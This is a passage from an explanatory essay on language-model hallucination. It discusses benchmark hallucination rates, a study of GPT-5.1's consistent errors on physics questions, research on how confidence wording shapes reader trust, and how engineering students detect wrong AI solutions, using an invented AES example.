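A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1% on the original questions. A likely explanation, from Kalai and colleagues, is that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate whether its answer is right. Jackson and colleagues found that among models with openly available weights, larger models were more accurate but did not consistently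 hallucinate less. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, had one of the better hallucination rates in that group, at 51%. It beat newer open models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, that are stronger at most other tasks.

### Obscure facts and common ones

None of these figures estimates how often a model will get AES wrong. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested each one on models from many companies to make sure it was hard enough. A question about whether AES is a block cipher would have failed that test, or else been removed with the other easy questions in version 1.1.

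This selection makes the test useful for comparing models but not for predicting errors in everyday use. The test consists of questions that models tend to get wrong, so a model with a 12% error rate on it could have a far lower one on the questions most people ask. The test also excludes web search, which many chat products use and which should help with obscure facts. On the other hand, models in those products usually aren't told that declining is better than being wrong.

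A test made up entirely of common facts could miss rare errors. If a model misstates such facts once in 10,000 answers, it would make no errors on 3,000 questions about 74% of the time. Artificial Analysis asks each question once, so its results also don't show whether a wrong answer is an unstable guess or a stable false belief. It normally runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, which would hide some of the variation even if it repeated the questions.

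The questions may also be biased in narrower ways, since they are all in English, many of the sources are British or American, and GPT-5's phrasing might suit related models. Developers could also have trained on the questions that the company published, but this concern seems minor because scores on public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated across 86 models and differed by 0.2 points on average.

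A smaller experiment comes closer to the AES case. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic Newtonian physics, asking each question 100 times at temperature 1. The model was right in 76% of the 2,000 runs. It answered 11 questions correctly every time and never got three of them right. On two of those three, it chose the same wrong option in all 100 runs.

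On 26 questions about electricity and magnetism it was right 57% of the time. It again got 11 questions right in every run, and it never got two others right. On one of them it picked the same wrong option in 87 runs.

So a released model can be consistently wrong about elementary material. It is less clear whether the model had the physics wrong or misread the diagrams. It saw each question as a screenshot, many of the questions rely on diagrams, and misreading an arrow the same way every time would also produce consistent errors. Deutsch and Oca didn't reword the questions or describe the diagrams in text, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

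### What readers infer from an answer

A wrong answer does the most harm when the reader believes it. Steyvers and colleagues studied how much people believe a model's answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025). Participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers compared those estimates with the model's own confidence, taken from its token probabilities.

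The study measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model separate right answers from wrong ones. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

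For the invented AES model, a calibration gap could mean that a reader is 90% sure the model's denial is true when the model gave it a probability of 30%. If the model adds two sentences about keystreams, the reader may become even more confident.

When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. Some of the useful information was therefore already in the model but hadn't reached the reader. The change helps only where the model's confidence is informative, because a wrong answer held with high confidence would get confident wording and be no easier to spot. The models in the study are also several generations old, so the size of the gaps today is an open question.

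The earlier experiment on answer openings gives an idea of how much wording matters. Participants relied on 96% of answers that began with "I am certain it's". If the invented AES model always sounds certain and its readers rely on its answers at the same rate, they accept a correct answer in 67% of conversations and a denial that AES is a block cipher in 29%.

If the wording follows the probabilities, "yes" comes with "I believe" (a reliance rate of 64%) and "no" with "I'm not sure" (4%). Readers then accept a correct answer in 45% of conversations and a denial in about 1%. Hedging removes nearly all of the harm but reduces the benefit by a third. Readers who don't rely on a hedged answer may recover some of that benefit by looking it up and finding that it was right.

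### Students judging GPT-5.1

Deutsch and Oca then tested whether people notice this kind of error. They recruited 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a relevant course. Each student saw four problems with solutions by GPT-5.1, which gave a chosen option and a short rationale. The students were told not to use AI tools. They judged whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

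Two of the solutions were wrong, one in mechanics and one in electricity and magnetism. GPT-5.1 made both errors in most of its runs, so asking it again would probably not have exposed them.

| Solution | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones, so they were better at rejecting errors than at accepting correct work. One sentence in the paper's results has this backwards, as the counts and the later discussion show. The paper's conclusion that students "do not reliably detect" hallucinations is harsh, since they caught 70 of the 76 wrong solutions. However, several of the six mistaken acceptances came with high confidence, and confidence was mostly high whether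 or not a judgment was right.

Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often did worse (a correlation of −0.36), and that those who trusted their own ability to spot hallucinations did somewhat worse (−0.30, just short of statistical significance). They describe this as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations, but the score behind both correlations counts all four judgments, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may have been too suspicious, or weaker at physics, rather than too trusting. The study had only four questions and 38 students, too few to tell which explanation is right.

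The survey conditions probably made the students more alert than usual. They knew that some solutions might be wrong, they had to judge each one, and half were wrong. If a model were wrong only 5% of the time and the students misjudged solutions at the same rates, they would accept about four of the 50 wrong solutions in every 1,000 and reject about 200 of the 950 right ones. Four out of five of their rejections would be mistakes. People who find that most of their suspicions are unfounded may well stop checking.

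Other readers have done much worse. Deutsch and Oca cite a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues, which found that more than half of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect. Participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's answers to correct human ones because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional. The difference between 8% and 40% may come from the subject, the length of the answers or how hard the errors were to see. Nobody has compared these groups under the same conditions.

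### When the reader has to ask

The engineering students had an advantage over most chatbot users because they could try to solve the problem themselves. Someone who asks whether AES is a block cipher usually doesn't know, so they can't check the answer against memory. The explanation may not help either, because "AES combines the message with a keystream" sounds like a reason to say it isn't one, and is true of AES in counter mode.

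How much a reader should believe a model's denial depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose a model answers questions like this one correctly 98% of the time, and it tells two people who know this that AES is not a block cipher. The first knows nothing about AES and starts out 50% sure that it is a block cipher, so this reader should now be 98% sure that it is not. The second is a cryptographer who was 99.99% sure that AES is a block cipher. The cryptographer's odds fall from 9,999 to 1 to about 204 to 1, which is still 99.5% confidence, so the cryptographer will conclude that the model made a mistake.

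It is sensible for the first reader to believe a source that is right 98% of the time. This trust becomes more sensible as models improve, so readers are less likely to question the rare wrong answer. The first reader could still ask a follow-up question, such as how many bits AES encrypts at a time. But to see that the reply, 128, contradicts the claim that AES is not a block cipher, they would already have to know that a block cipher is one that encrypts fixed-size blocks.
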